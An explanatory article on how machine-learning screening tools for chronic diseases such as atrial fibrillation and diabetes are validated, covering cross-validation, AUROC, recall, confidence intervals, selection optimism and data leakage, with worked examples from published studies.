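# Validating machine-learning screening tools for chronic disease: what cross-validated AUROC and recall show, and what they leave open

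## What is a screening model, and what does it mean to validate one?

Screening means looking for a disease in people who have not been diagnosed with it, usually before they notice symptoms, so that treatment or prevention can begin early. As a first step, a screening model gives each person a score based on health records or survey answers. People with high scores are then offered a confirmatory test or preventive care. Chronic diseases are a natural target because type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease and some heart conditions can develop for years without obvious signs. Many recent models are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm uses the records of many past patients to find combinations of age, illnesses, measurements and habits associated with the disease.

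Validating such a model means checking its scores against who turned out to have the disease, normally among people whose records were not used to build it. "Validation" can refer to several different tests, so a model can accurately be described as "validated" even if nobody has yet tested it outside the dataset it came from.

### One person's path through a screening programme

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often causes no symptoms and raises the risk of stroke. *Perceptions of healthcare professionals on the use of a risk prediction model*, a 2025 interview study from English general practice, cites estimates that up to 35% of the disease burden is undiagnosed and that 15% of strokes occur in people with undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. Anticoagulants, drugs that make blood less likely to clot, can lower the stroke risk. In *Risk-Guided Screening for Atrial Fibrillation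 Using Electronic Health Records*, Nadarajah, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a model, FIND-AF 2.0, to find people worth testing and then tried it on patients.

A screening model might be applied to a 72-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes who is registered with a British general practice and has no recorded heart-rhythm problem. The model calculates a score from twelve items in his record: his age, his sex, and the presence or absence of ten conditions, including his two. The programme flags anyone who scores above a threshold of 0.0053, so it would flag him if his score were 0.008. Nadarajah and colleagues chose this threshold to mark off the top tenth of the general population without known atrial fibrillation. Whether a doctor may read his score as a 0.8% risk depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates.

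So he gets an invitation, and if he accepts, a handheld recorder arrives by post. For the confirmatory test, he records his heart's electrical activity four times a day for three weeks. At least 30 seconds of completely irregular rhythm counts as atrial fibrillation if two specialists who do not know his risk category confirm it. His family doctor receives the result and decides whether to prescribe an anticoagulant.

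Most people flagged for further testing turn out not to have the disease. Of the 1,021 participants above the threshold, 46 (4.5%) had atrial fibrillation. The researchers also gave recorders to 902 people below the threshold, and 5 (0.6%) had it. Doctors prescribed anticoagulants to 49 of the 51 people with a new diagnosis. However, only 1,960 of the 17,063 people invited consented to take part, so much of the potential benefit was lost before monitoring began.

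A screening score is of little use without follow-up. In *Artificial Intelligence Model Development and Validation*, a chapter for the US National Academy of Medicine, Liu, Estiri and colleagues (2022) describe a patient whose risk estimate suggests undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. If her clinic has no equipment to monitor her heart rhythm, the estimate does not improve her care.

### Three tasks that look alike

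The data for building a model have one row per person and a column, called the label, that marks who counts as a case. The label determines what the model learns to detect. In chronic disease research, it can mean three different things, and papers that use different meanings are easy to confuse.

Some models look for disease that is present but undiagnosed. In *Use of Automated Machine Learning to Detect Undiagnosed Diabetes in US Adults*, Liu, Ssewamala and colleagues (2025) used data from a US health survey that includes blood tests, and kept only people who said that no health professional had ever told them they had diabetes. Cases were those whose blood still met a diagnostic criterion, such as a haemoglobin A1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) of 6.5% or more. The label therefore depends on how strictly diabetes is defined, but not on whether a doctor had noticed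 it. The main analysis required only one raised test, although guidelines generally recommend a second. When two were required, the AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case) fell from 0.909 to 0.823, and the share of cases caught fell from 70% to 44%.

Other models forecast disease that a person does not yet have. Their data must record traits at one date and whether the person was diagnosed within a stated period afterwards. Medical writers call a model diagnostic if it estimates whether disease is present now, and prognostic if it estimates whether something will happen later. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a 2015 reporting guideline known as TRIPOD, sets out that distinction. Machine-learning writers tend to say "predict" for both, because, as *Methodological guidance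 on clinical prediction models in mental health research* (2026) explains, the unknown value need not lie in the future. Reviewers do not agree on the terms either. In *A systematic review of clinical health conditions predicted by machine learning*, Abdulazeem, Whitelaw and colleagues (2023) call models of whether a disorder will occur "incident diagnostic" and keep "prognostic" for outcomes such as complications, hospitalization and death. To tell which kind of model a paper describes, a reader therefore has to check the outcome label in the data rather than rely on the title.

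Many models recognise people who already have a diagnosis. *Machine Learning with Social Determinants of Health for Cross-Sectional Diabetes Classification* (Kung, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) used an annual US telephone survey that asks whether a health professional has "ever told you that you had diabetes". People with undiagnosed diabetes answer no and are recorded as non-cases. The model's AUROC was 0.743 with demographic, social, financial and behavioural variables, and rose to 0.811 when health care use and other illnesses were added. A recent check-up and a regular doctor were among the ten most influential variables, which makes sense because people who see doctors are more likely to be diagnosed. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes may well get a lower score because they stay away from clinics, which is the opposite of what screening requires.

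Kung and colleagues acknowledge this. *AI-driven analysis of diabetes risk determinants in U.S. adults* (2025) compared 18 models on the 2015 edition of the same survey and presented the results as useful for early detection. That does not follow, because a telephone survey can show that a model separates people who know they have diabetes from everyone else, which is different from detecting the disease early. Identifying people with known diabetes has its own uses. *Assessing the Impact of Computable Type 2 Diabetes Phenotypes* (2025) describes reusable search queries that find patients with a given condition in large databases, so that researchers can study them or health services can reach them.

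The task a prevention programme needs a model to perform depends on what the programme plans to do next. A programme that aims to treat disease early needs a model that detects undiagnosed disease, which a test can then confirm. One that aims to stop disease from starting needs a forecast, because the people it hopes to help would test negative now. Recognising patients who are already diagnosed serves neither purpose. Ravi and Olickal (2026), in *Machine learning-based risk prediction models for type 2 diabetes in primary care*, found only four studies that met their criteria. Two forecast diabetes, and two looked for undiagnosed diabetes or prediabetes. They ask researchers to keep the tasks separate because the outcomes, target populations, time horizons and validation requirements differ.

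FIND-AF 2.0 was trained to predict diagnoses recorded within the next six months, although its purpose is to find atrial fibrillation that is already present. Using future diagnoses as a substitute for existing disease is plausible over such a short period, since atrial fibrillation recorded in May may well have been present in January. But as Nadarajah and colleagues acknowledge, the records omit silent, undiagnosed cases, which are the ones the programme is meant to find. The home recordings made up for much of this omission, so they are better evidence for the screening use than any result from the records alone.

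### The two-by-two table

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 adults with no known diagnosis, 500 of whom have the disease. The model flags 400 of those 500, as well as 1,900 people who do not have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,900 | 2,300 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 7,600 | 7,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

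- Prevalence is the share of the population that has the disease: 500 out of 10,000, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags: 400 out of 500, or 80%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model leaves unflagged: 7,600 out of 9,500, also 80%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease: 400 out of 2,300, or about 17%. Machine learning calls it precision.

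Recall and specificity each use counts from only one column of the table, sick people for recall and healthy people for specificity. Positive predictive value uses the row of positive results, which includes both groups, so it changes with the proportion of sick people among those tested.

In the diabetes study by Liu and colleagues, the test set held 3,514 people, and the model flagged 482 of the 686 with undiagnosed diabetes and 270 of the 2,828 without it. That gives a recall of 70%, a specificity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 64%. The positive predictive value was this high partly because about 20% of the test set had undiagnosed diabetes. The selection rules helped raise that share, because a person needed results from all three blood tests to count as free of diabetes, while a single raised result was enough to count as a case. With the same recall and specificity, the model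 would catch about 351 people with the disease among the 10,000 adults above and raise about 907 false alarms, giving a positive predictive value of 28%.

This affects recall less, though the way researchers recruit people can still change it. In the home-recording study, FIND-AF 2.0 identified 46 of 51 cases, a recall of 90%. The researchers had deliberately recruited about half the participants from above the threshold, so they did not report specificity or AUROC. That choice also affected recall. If only a quarter of participants had come from above the threshold, with the same detection rates in each group, recall would have been about 73%.

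### The stages of evidence

A screening model goes through several kinds of test before it is used in patient care, and each kind measures something different. FIND-AF 2.0 is further through this testing than most models.

| Stage | Question it answers | FIND-AF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Which combinations of traits go with the disease? | Learned from 1,664,911 UK records |
| Internal validation | Does the model work on other people from the same dataset? | AUROC of 0.819 in 416,228 UK records held back for testing |
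| External validation | Does the finished model, unchanged, work in another place, period or health system? | AUROC between 0.747 and 0.835 in Japan, Israel, Canada and Hong Kong |
| Study of effects on care | Are patients better off when a service uses the model? | Home recordings from 1,923 people; no randomised trial yet |
| Monitoring | Does the model keep working in routine use? | Pilot in the National Health Service |

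Internal validation can use a single split, as here, or cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. Either way, the test patients come from the same source as the training patients, so they are similar kinds of people with records coded in the same way.

The home-recording study falls between external validation and a study of effects. It shows that atrial fibrillation is more common among people above the threshold than below it, and that doctors act on the finding. Because it had no comparison group under ordinary care, it cannot show that the programme found cases that would otherwise have been missed, let alone that it prevented strokes. Nadarajah and colleagues say that this needs a randomised trial.

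A Swedish trial of a different model shows why the comparison group matters. *Systematic, randomized atrial fibrillation screening using detailed phenotyping* (2025) reports that doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation within six months in 3.8% of high-risk people invited to screening, 2.2% of high-risk people who were not invited, and 0.7% of uninvited people from the general older population. The more than fivefold difference between the first and last groups reflects both the choice of high-risk people and the offer of a test. Only the difference between the two high-risk groups isolates the offer of screening, and it could have been chance (P = 0.07).

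Most published models are far from this stage. *Machine Learning Models for Patient Screening Using Routinely Collected Data* (Mazurek, 2025) reviewed 21 studies, published since 2020, of screening models for primary care. All 21 did internal validation, but only six also did external validation. Most of the externally validated models held up, which is encouraging, but six studies is a small number, and nobody knows how the models in the other fifteen would have performed.

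Mazurek's exact count deserves some caution because it comes from a single-author narrative review, but reviews with different inclusion criteria found much the same. Hunik, Chaabouni and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care*, found external validation in 2 of 15 papers based on health records and judged none of the 15 to be at low risk of bias. Ravi and Olickal found it in one of the four diabetes studies they reviewed. In the much larger review by Abdulazeem and colleagues, 81 of 106 studies developed a model without testing it externally.

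These are counts of papers, and a model may be tested further after its first paper. Mazurek lists the original FIND-AF, published in 2023, among the models with internal validation only, but a four-country test of its successor followed three years later. Use in practice is even rarer. Only four of the 106 studies reviewed by Abdulazeem and colleagues reported applying their models in real primary care.

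## What does a cross-validated score estimate?

The FIND-AF 2.0 study had enough data to hold back hundreds of thousands of records for testing and still leave plenty for training. When a study has only a few dozen cases, holding many back would leave too few to train on. Cross-validation is the usual solution, because it uses every record for both training and testing, but never in the same round.

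### Five folds, step by step

Suppose a dataset holds 1,200 people, 60 of whom have the disease. With five folds, researchers proceed as follows:

1. Divide the people at random into five groups of 240, called folds.
2. Set the first fold aside and train a model on the other 960 people.
3. Use that model to score the 240 people in the first fold.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, training a new model from scratch each time.
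5. Compare the 1,200 scores with who had the disease, and calculate AUROC, recall and any other measures.

Each person gets one score, from a model trained without their record. Five different models produce these scores, and researchers usually discard all five. They train a sixth model on all 1,200 people for use with patients. Because that leaves nobody to test it on, they use the five models' results to estimate how well it will perform.

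That is only fair if all six models are built by the same procedure. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) treat every step that uses the data as part of training, including filling in missing values and choosing variables, and they repeat all these steps within each training set. Doing any of them on the whole dataset beforehand is a form of leakage.

Purely random folds can contain uneven numbers of cases. A fold of 240 people would contain 12 of the 60 cases on average, but it could easily contain 8 or 16. Stratification prevents this by dividing the cases and the non-cases among the folds separately, so that each fold gets 12 cases and 228 non-cases.

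Health records raise another difficulty, because one patient may have many rows, perhaps one for each visit. If these rows are spread across folds, a model can learn to recognise a patient in training and then be tested on the same patient, which is leakage across folds. Grouped folds prevent this by keeping all of a patient's records together. Baygin and colleagues derive this approach from the general rule that whatever will be new when the model is in use, which in screening is the patient, must also be new in the test. When the folds can't be perfectly balanced without splitting a patient's records, they prioritise keeping the records together.

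Extra rows from the same person also add less information than rows from new people. In an example from the same tutorial, 600 segments of brain recordings come from 30 people, and segments from the same person have a correlation of 0.6. The 600 segments carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Cross-validation commonly uses five or ten folds. With five, each model learns from only 80% of the data, so it will tend to be slightly worse than the final model, and the cross-validated score will tend to be slightly too low. *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020) measured this bias on artificial data, where the true AUROC was known. The cross-validated AUROC was lower than that of the model trained on the whole sample, but much closer to that of models trained on 90% of it. Using more folds reduces this bias, but it requires training more models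 and testing each on fewer people, and it does not necessarily make the score more stable.

### Averaged and pooled AUROC

Researchers can get a single AUROC from five folds by calculating it within each fold and averaging the five results, or by pooling all 1,200 scores and calculating it once. The results can differ because AUROC is calculated from pairs of one case and one non-case. The example has 60 × 1,140 = 68,400 such pairs, and only 13,680 of them, a fifth, fall within a single fold. In the rest, the case and the non-case were scored by different models. If one model gives everybody slightly higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC reflects that difference as well as the differences between people.

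Differences between folds in the share of cases tend to lower the pooled AUROC as well as add noise, as *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) explained. When a fold has more than its share of cases, the other four have fewer, so the model trained on them is fitted to a lower prevalence and gives lower scores. Those lower scores go to the fold with the extra cases. On random data, where AUROC should be 0.5, the paper reported pooled values below 0.3.

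The effect is most extreme in leave-one-out cross-validation, where every fold is one person and pooling is the only option. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.23 on random data with logistic regression, which adds up weighted traits to give a probability. With random forests, which average many decision trees, the AUROC was 0.48. The bias disappeared when every fold had exactly the same proportion of cases. Across 49 public datasets, correcting the imbalance raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81, but the AUROC of a published preterm birth model rose only from 0.692 to 0.697.

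Stratified folds remove most of the problem, but not always all of it. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) tests whether eye movements distinguish native from non-native readers. When the labels were shuffled, the pooled AUROC averaged 0.48 to 0.49 with balanced folds and 0.41 with unbalanced ones.

Experts disagree about which figure to report. Parker and colleagues recommend the average across folds, while Baygin and colleagues generally prefer the pooled curve as the more transparent main result. For AUROC, the argument for the average is stronger because it avoids a known bias, but it needs enough cases in every fold. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) points out that averages vary widely in small datasets and that a fold without cases has no AUROC. With 12 cases in each stratified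 fold, the choice should make little difference. Recall is simpler because researchers can add up the cases caught in each fold.

### The model in hand and the average model

A clinic wants to know how often the model it is about to use will be wrong. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) show in *Cross-validation* that cross-validation estimates this less well than it estimates the average error of all the models that the same procedure would produce from many datasets of the same size, drawn from the same population. Some of those datasets would yield a good model and others a poor one, so the clinic's model may have a higher or lower error than the average.

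They prove this for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, the textbook method of choosing the line that minimises squared errors. Their proof assumes a truly linear relationship and normally distributed noise of constant size. The argument is short:

- The true error of the final model depends on its coefficients, the weights that it gives to each trait.
- The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the actual outcomes and the fitted line.
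- For given traits, a classical result makes the coefficients and the residuals statistically independent.

So the cross-validated error contains no information about whether this particular set of coefficients turned out well or badly. Bates and colleagues restate the result using a second dataset with the same traits but freshly drawn outcomes. Cross-validation on that second dataset would estimate the first model's error just as well as cross-validation on the first.

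Another theorem covers datasets in which the number of traits grows in proportion to the number of people. For these datasets, cross-validation estimates the performance of the model in hand with a larger mean squared error than it estimates average performance. The difference becomes negligible if the number of traits stays fixed while the number of people grows.

These results don't prove anything about AUROC or the tree-based models that many screening studies use. For logistic regression, the evidence comes from simulations and is milder. The cross-validated error weakly tracked the error of the particular trained model and was only slightly closer to the average error. Based on its own simulations, the 2012 paper *Estimating misclassification error* advised against using cross-validation at all to estimate the error of one particular trained classifier.

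How much the model in hand differs from the average model depends on the data. A model with twelve inputs and more than a million training records would come out nearly the same from any other sample of that size, so it is practically the same as the average model. With 60 cases and several hundred laboratory values, the two may be quite different, and finding out how well the model in hand performs requires testing the final version, unchanged, on new people.

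### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

A 90% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it would miss the true value in 10% of many repetitions of a study. The simplest way to calculate one for a cross-validated error rate is to record the prediction for each person as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then divide the standard deviation of those results by the square root of the number of people. The interval extends 1.645 times that figure above and below the error rate.

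Bates and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which were related to the outcome. They used a form of logistic regression that discards most features, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10% rate.

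The cause is correlation between folds. The simple formula treats the 90 results as independent, as if each came from a separate experiment. But each person is a test case for one model and a training case for all the others. An unusual patient in fold one affects every model that scores folds two to ten, and so nudges many of the results together. With ten folds of nine people, the variance of the average error is

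variance = (1/90) *a* + (8/90) *b* + (81/90) *c*

where *a* is the variance of a single result, *b* is the covariance between two results in the same fold, and *c* is the covariance between results in different folds. The simple formula keeps only the first term. Even a very small *c* matters because its weight is 81 times that of *a*. In this example the true variance was about 2.65 times the estimate, and an average correlation of only about 0.02 between results is enough to produce that.

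Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of a cross-validated score's variance from a single run.

The example is hard because it has eleven times as many features as people. In an easier simulation with 100 people and 20 features, the intervals missed 14% or 18% of the time, depending on how predictable the outcome was. The problem fades as the number of people grows well beyond the number of features. It also affects ranking measures. Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*, studied models of the time until an event. They used the C-index, a close relative of AUROC that measures how often the model ranks two patients in the right order. The ordinary intervals were again too narrow, and more so when features outnumbered people.

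Many papers give no interval and instead report a score such as "0.82 ± 0.02", where the second number is the standard deviation across folds. This measures how much the score varied between folds and is not a margin of error for new patients. Repeating the whole procedure with new random folds does not solve this, because it shows how much the result depends on the way the data were split but adds no patients. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, accuracy over 20 repetitions had a standard deviation of just 1.2 percentage points, but the dataset still had only 120 observations, 20 of them positive.

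### Optimism from tuning and from picking the winner

Researchers usually try more than one training recipe. Most algorithms have settings that researchers must choose before training, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Tuning means trying different values and keeping the one with the best cross-validated score. Researchers often compare algorithms in the same way. The 2025 study of US diabetes survey data, for example, compared 18 models.

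The best score among several models therefore partly reflects luck. Suppose 20 models all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and each estimate is typically off by 0.03 in either direction. If those errors were independent, the highest of the 20 estimates would average about 0.81. In practice, all the models are tested on the same patients, so their errors tend to be correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* warns that the inflation can be considerable when researchers try many configurations on fewer than a few hundred people.

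Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on simulated data. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 in each class, and 6,000 features unrelated to the class, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new data. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the cross-validated error of the best setting. That error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one kind of classifier and in 38% for the other.

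Choosing among methods has the same effect on a larger scale. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) shuffled the labels in real gene data from studies of colon and prostate cancer, which removed any link between the genes and the disease. For each shuffle, they ran 124 variants of ten common methods and kept the lowest error rate. The median of these lowest rates was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data. A reader who saw only the lowest rate could not tell that it was an artefact.

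There are signs that many published results are inflated. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, extracted 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers. Honestly reported values should form a smooth curve, but there were too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which are popular cut-offs for calling a model "good" or "excellent", and too few just below. Journals' preference for impressive results could explain some of this, but the pattern was similar in *PLOS ONE*, which has a stated policy of welcoming negative findings. The method cannot show which papers have inflated figures, or whether the researchers inflated them deliberately or believed they were following standard practice.

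Cross-validation can still be used to choose a model. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets and found that ordinary cross-validation generally picked a model about as good as the one picked by nested cross-validation, provided that the algorithms had few settings to tune. Inflated scores do little harm to the choice if they are inflated about equally for every candidate, but the winning score is misleading when published as the performance to expect. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) cites an extreme case from sonar classification, in which the selected model had a cross-validated error of 3% and a test error of 25%.

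### Two procedures called nested cross-validation

The careful procedure is nested cross-validation, a name that unfortunately covers two different things.

The older kind of nested cross-validation keeps tuning separate from testing. In the 1,200-person dataset, the researchers set aside an outer fold of 240 people and divide the remaining 960 into five inner folds, which they use to compare settings. They then train a model on all 960 with the best setting and test it on the 240. They repeat this for each of the five outer folds. With 20 candidate settings, they train 505 models, compared with 100 for ordinary tuning. The best setting may differ between outer folds, which is acceptable because the result describes the whole procedure of tuning and then training. To produce the final model, the researchers run that procedure once more on all 1,200 people.

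In simulations by Varma and Simon, the error estimated by nested cross-validation came very close to the error on independent data. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone had already described the same method under another name. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) used it with five outer and five inner folds because it compared a large number of modelling pipelines. Researchers sometimes nest only part of the work. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that nesting the choice of variables then matters more than nesting the tuning.

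Bates and colleagues use the same name for a method of estimating uncertainty. They too set one fold aside, but they run a full cross-validation on the remaining folds and compare its estimate with the error observed in the fold set aside. The square of that gap reflects both the error in the cross-validation estimate and the noise from testing on a small fold. They estimate the noise from the spread of results within the fold and subtract it. Averaging the remainder over many random splits gives the typical squared error of cross-validation, and its square root sets the width of the confidence interval.

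In a second run of the 90-observation simulation, the ordinary intervals missed 28% of the time. The new ones missed 13% of the time and were about one and a half times as wide. The new method requires roughly 1,000 times as much model fitting, which took about ten seconds in one example but could be impractical for a large model. Sun and Tibshirani found that the method also gave valid intervals for the C-index.

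A paper that reports "nested cross-validation" may therefore have dealt with only one of the two problems. Keeping tuning separate from testing removes optimism from the score but leaves the usual confidence interval too narrow. The method for intervals corrects the width, but if the researchers had already chosen their settings using the same data, the interval will be built around a score that is too high.

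### How much 60 cases can say about recall

Even with perfect procedure, a recall figure depends on how many cases there were to catch. Suppose the models in the example flagged 51 of the 60 people with the disease, a recall of 85%. Another 60 patients from the same population might have given 47 or 54. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that behaves well in small samples, gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result. For a proportion *p* observed in *n* people, the 95% interval is

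( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 74% to 92%. At the upper end the model misses about one case in twelve, and at the lower end about one in four. The 1,140 people without the disease don't narrow this interval, but they do make the specificity estimate more precise. If the model left 912 of them (80%) unflagged, the interval for specificity would be about 78% to 82%. To estimate a recall of 85% to within three percentage points either way, the study would need nearly 550 cases.

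Large studies can have this problem too. The 90% recall of FIND-AF 2.0 in the home-recording study is based on only 51 cases, so the same formula gives an interval of about 79% to 96%. This interval doesn't account for how the researchers recruited people.

In cross-validation, the Wilson interval is best read as showing the minimum uncertainty. It assumes one fixed model and independent results, but here five models trained on overlapping data flagged the cases. It also assumes that the threshold was chosen without looking at these 60 cases. Baygin and colleagues keep that choice, like tuning, within the training data because a threshold picked to look good on the test patients will look better on them than on other patients.

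Suppose the researchers kept each patient in one fold, tuned within the training data, disclosed every model they tried and gave realistic intervals, and the AUROC was still well above 0.5. They could check it by shuffling the disease labels and rerunning the entire analysis, which should bring the AUROC back to about 0.5. A result that passes this check is good evidence that this kind of data contains a signal about the disease. It is also good evidence that this procedure can learn the signal from about a thousand people well enough to rank others from the same source, which does not include patients at another hospital or at the same one five years later.

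## How can faulty data produce a high score?

A model can score well in a carefully run cross-validation and still be useless for screening, because all the folds come from the same file. If a fault runs throughout the file, it is in both the training and test data. A model that learns to rely on the fault in training can do so again in testing, which raises its score.

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum described a review of 415 studies of models built during the COVID-19 pandemic to detect the disease from lung images. Only 62 studies passed two standard quality checklists, and even among those, 16 had used images of children's lungs as the healthy controls and images of adults' lungs as the COVID-19 cases. A model could score highly on such data by telling adults from children. Dividing the images differently would not reveal the problem, because every fold would contain the same mix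 of healthy children and sick adults.

The label-shuffling check would not reveal it either, because shuffling breaks the link between age and the label along with every other link.

### Copies of the same record

Grouped folds keep all of a patient's records together, but only if each row has a patient identifier. When a file contains copied rows and no patient identifiers, random folds separate many of the copies. With five folds, if a test row has one exact copy elsewhere in the file, there is an 80% chance that the copy and its label are in the training data.

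Suppose a model catches 60% of the cases that are new to it and 100% of those with a copy in its training data. If 30% of the test cases have such a copy, the measured recall will be 72%. Duplicates raise scores most for methods that can fit individual rows closely, such as random forests. They raise the score of a logistic regression with a dozen inputs much less, so they can make the worse of two models look better.

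Identical rows are not always copies, because many people will give the same answers to a survey with a few yes-or-no questions. Coincidence is much less plausible when the rows also agree on exact age, weight and blood sugar.

The same person can also appear in both the training and test data. In *CardioMeta* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues developed a model of diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease on US health survey data from 2011 to 2018. They tested it on the release covering 2017 to March 2020, which also contains the 2017–2018 participants. They report separating the records used for model selection, but not whether this removed everyone used for training. If it did not, they tested the model partly on people it was trained on.

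### Oversampling before the split

In most screening datasets, people without the disease far outnumber those with it, and researchers often add artificial cases to even out the numbers. A popular method called SMOTE takes a real case, picks another case with similar traits, and creates a new one at a random point between them:

new case = *x* + *u*(*y* − *x*)

Here *x* and *y* are the traits of the two real cases, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. A 60-year-old with a body mass index of 30 and a 64-year-old with an index of 34 might produce an artificial 61-year-old with an index of 31.

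If researchers add artificial cases only to the training data, the test data are unaffected, although the predicted risks will usually need correcting. If they add them before dividing the data, the test no longer measures performance on real patients. In the earlier dataset, 60 of the 1,200 people had the disease. Balancing it would require 1,080 artificial cases, so about 95% of the cases in the test folds would be artificial. Researchers would generate an average of 18 artificial cases from each real one. When the real case is in the test fold, about 14 of those 18 would be in the training data, where they act as near-copies of it.

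The balanced test data also have a prevalence of 50% instead of 5%. With recall and specificity both at 80%, the positive predictive value would be 80% in these data but about 17% among real patients.

It is less certain how much this matters in practice. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) cites an audit of medical machine-learning papers in which oversampling or scaling before the split raised the AUROC by up to 0.05, enough to change which model ranked first. Scaling makes measurements comparable, usually by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. One person in 1,200 hardly changes either figure, and scaling doesn't use the labels, so oversampling probably caused most of the increase.

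There is also evidence that SMOTE can make a model worse when researchers keep the test data separate. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) found that a version of SMOTE reduced the AUROC from 0.843 to 0.809 and made training about 150 times slower (*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*). If a paper reports large gains from oversampling, it is worth checking at what stage the researchers applied it.

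### Predictors that follow from the diagnosis

Some information exists only because a doctor has already found the disease. After a heart attack, a patient is likely to have scans, receive other heart diagnoses and start new drugs. A model that uses this information will rank such patients highly, but a person with undiagnosed disease has little or none of it in their record. White and colleagues list using such information among questionable research practices and give the example of blood tests taken after the outcome.

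In their main experiment, Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how much such items can add to a score. They used the 2022 edition of the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, the annual US telephone survey behind several of the diabetes models described earlier. Of the 442,067 respondents in their data, 25,108 (5.7%) reported having ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. Many papers that use this survey or datasets derived from it report an AUROC of about 0.89 for heart disease, and the researchers wanted to know what produced that figure.

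The researchers' procedure was careful by the standards of the previous section. They compared ten models, including two forms of logistic regression, several methods based on decision trees, a neural network, and two "foundation models", which come pretrained for tables of data and need no further training on the task. For each set of predictors, they randomly split the respondents into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, and they did this with five random seeds. They chose the predictors in each set before fitting any model, and no test result influenced their choices.

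| Predictors | Number | AUROC, lowest to highest of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 39 | 0.8905 to 0.8933 |
| Without angina or coronary heart disease diagnosis, and without chest CT scan | 37 | 0.8395 to 0.8440 |
| Also without previous stroke | 36 | 0.8309 to 0.8362 |
| Only answers that need no contact with a clinician, such as age, weight and smoking | 15 | 0.8178 to 0.8225 |

With the full set of predictors, every model again scored 0.89. Removing two predictors, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, lowered each model's score by 0.049 to 0.051. The ten models then scored within 0.0045 of one another, so removing those two made about eleven times as much difference as the choice between the best and worst model.

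A loss of 0.05 in AUROC means the models put about 16 in 100 pairs of a case and a non-case in the wrong order, instead of 11. The positive predictive value, averaged over different levels of recall, dropped from about 0.42 to about 0.26.

A fall in AUROC does not by itself prove leakage, because removing any useful predictor, such as age, would also lower it. The case against these two predictors depends on when they become known, which is somewhat uncertain here. Respondents reported whether they had ever had each diagnosis, so their answers don't show whether the angina or the heart attack came first. Angina often precedes a heart attack, and in a forecast based on dated records it would be a valid predictor. Some of the lost 0.05 may therefore have come from real predictive information.

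Removing two predictors may not have eliminated the leakage. Bin Tareaf and colleagues point out that other predictors, such as the time since a person's last check-up, may still reflect care that followed the diagnosis. The paper's title is also slightly too strong. Leakage can explain the gap between 0.84 and 0.89, but the models had an AUROC of about 0.82 even when they used only 15 simple answers.

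Everyone counted as a case already knew their diagnosis, as was also true for the diabetes models built on this survey, so even the stricter test did not measure how well the models find undiagnosed disease.

Hospital records pose a similar problem. Bin Tareaf and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ramadan and colleagues on models that predict what will happen during a hospital stay. If such a model uses diagnosis codes from the same stay, some codes may describe the event it is supposed to predict. Hospitals often finalise the codes only after the patient has left, so the model would not have them when staff needed the prediction.

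### Predictors that also define the label

The leak is more direct when researchers use the same measurement to decide who has the disease and to predict it. In the survey data used for CardioMeta, a person counted as having diabetes if they reported a diagnosis, took diabetes drugs or insulin, or had a haemoglobin A1c or fasting glucose above a diagnostic threshold. A model that receives the A1c value can learn the threshold. A clinic learns nothing new from that prediction, because anyone with the A1c result can compare it with the threshold themselves.

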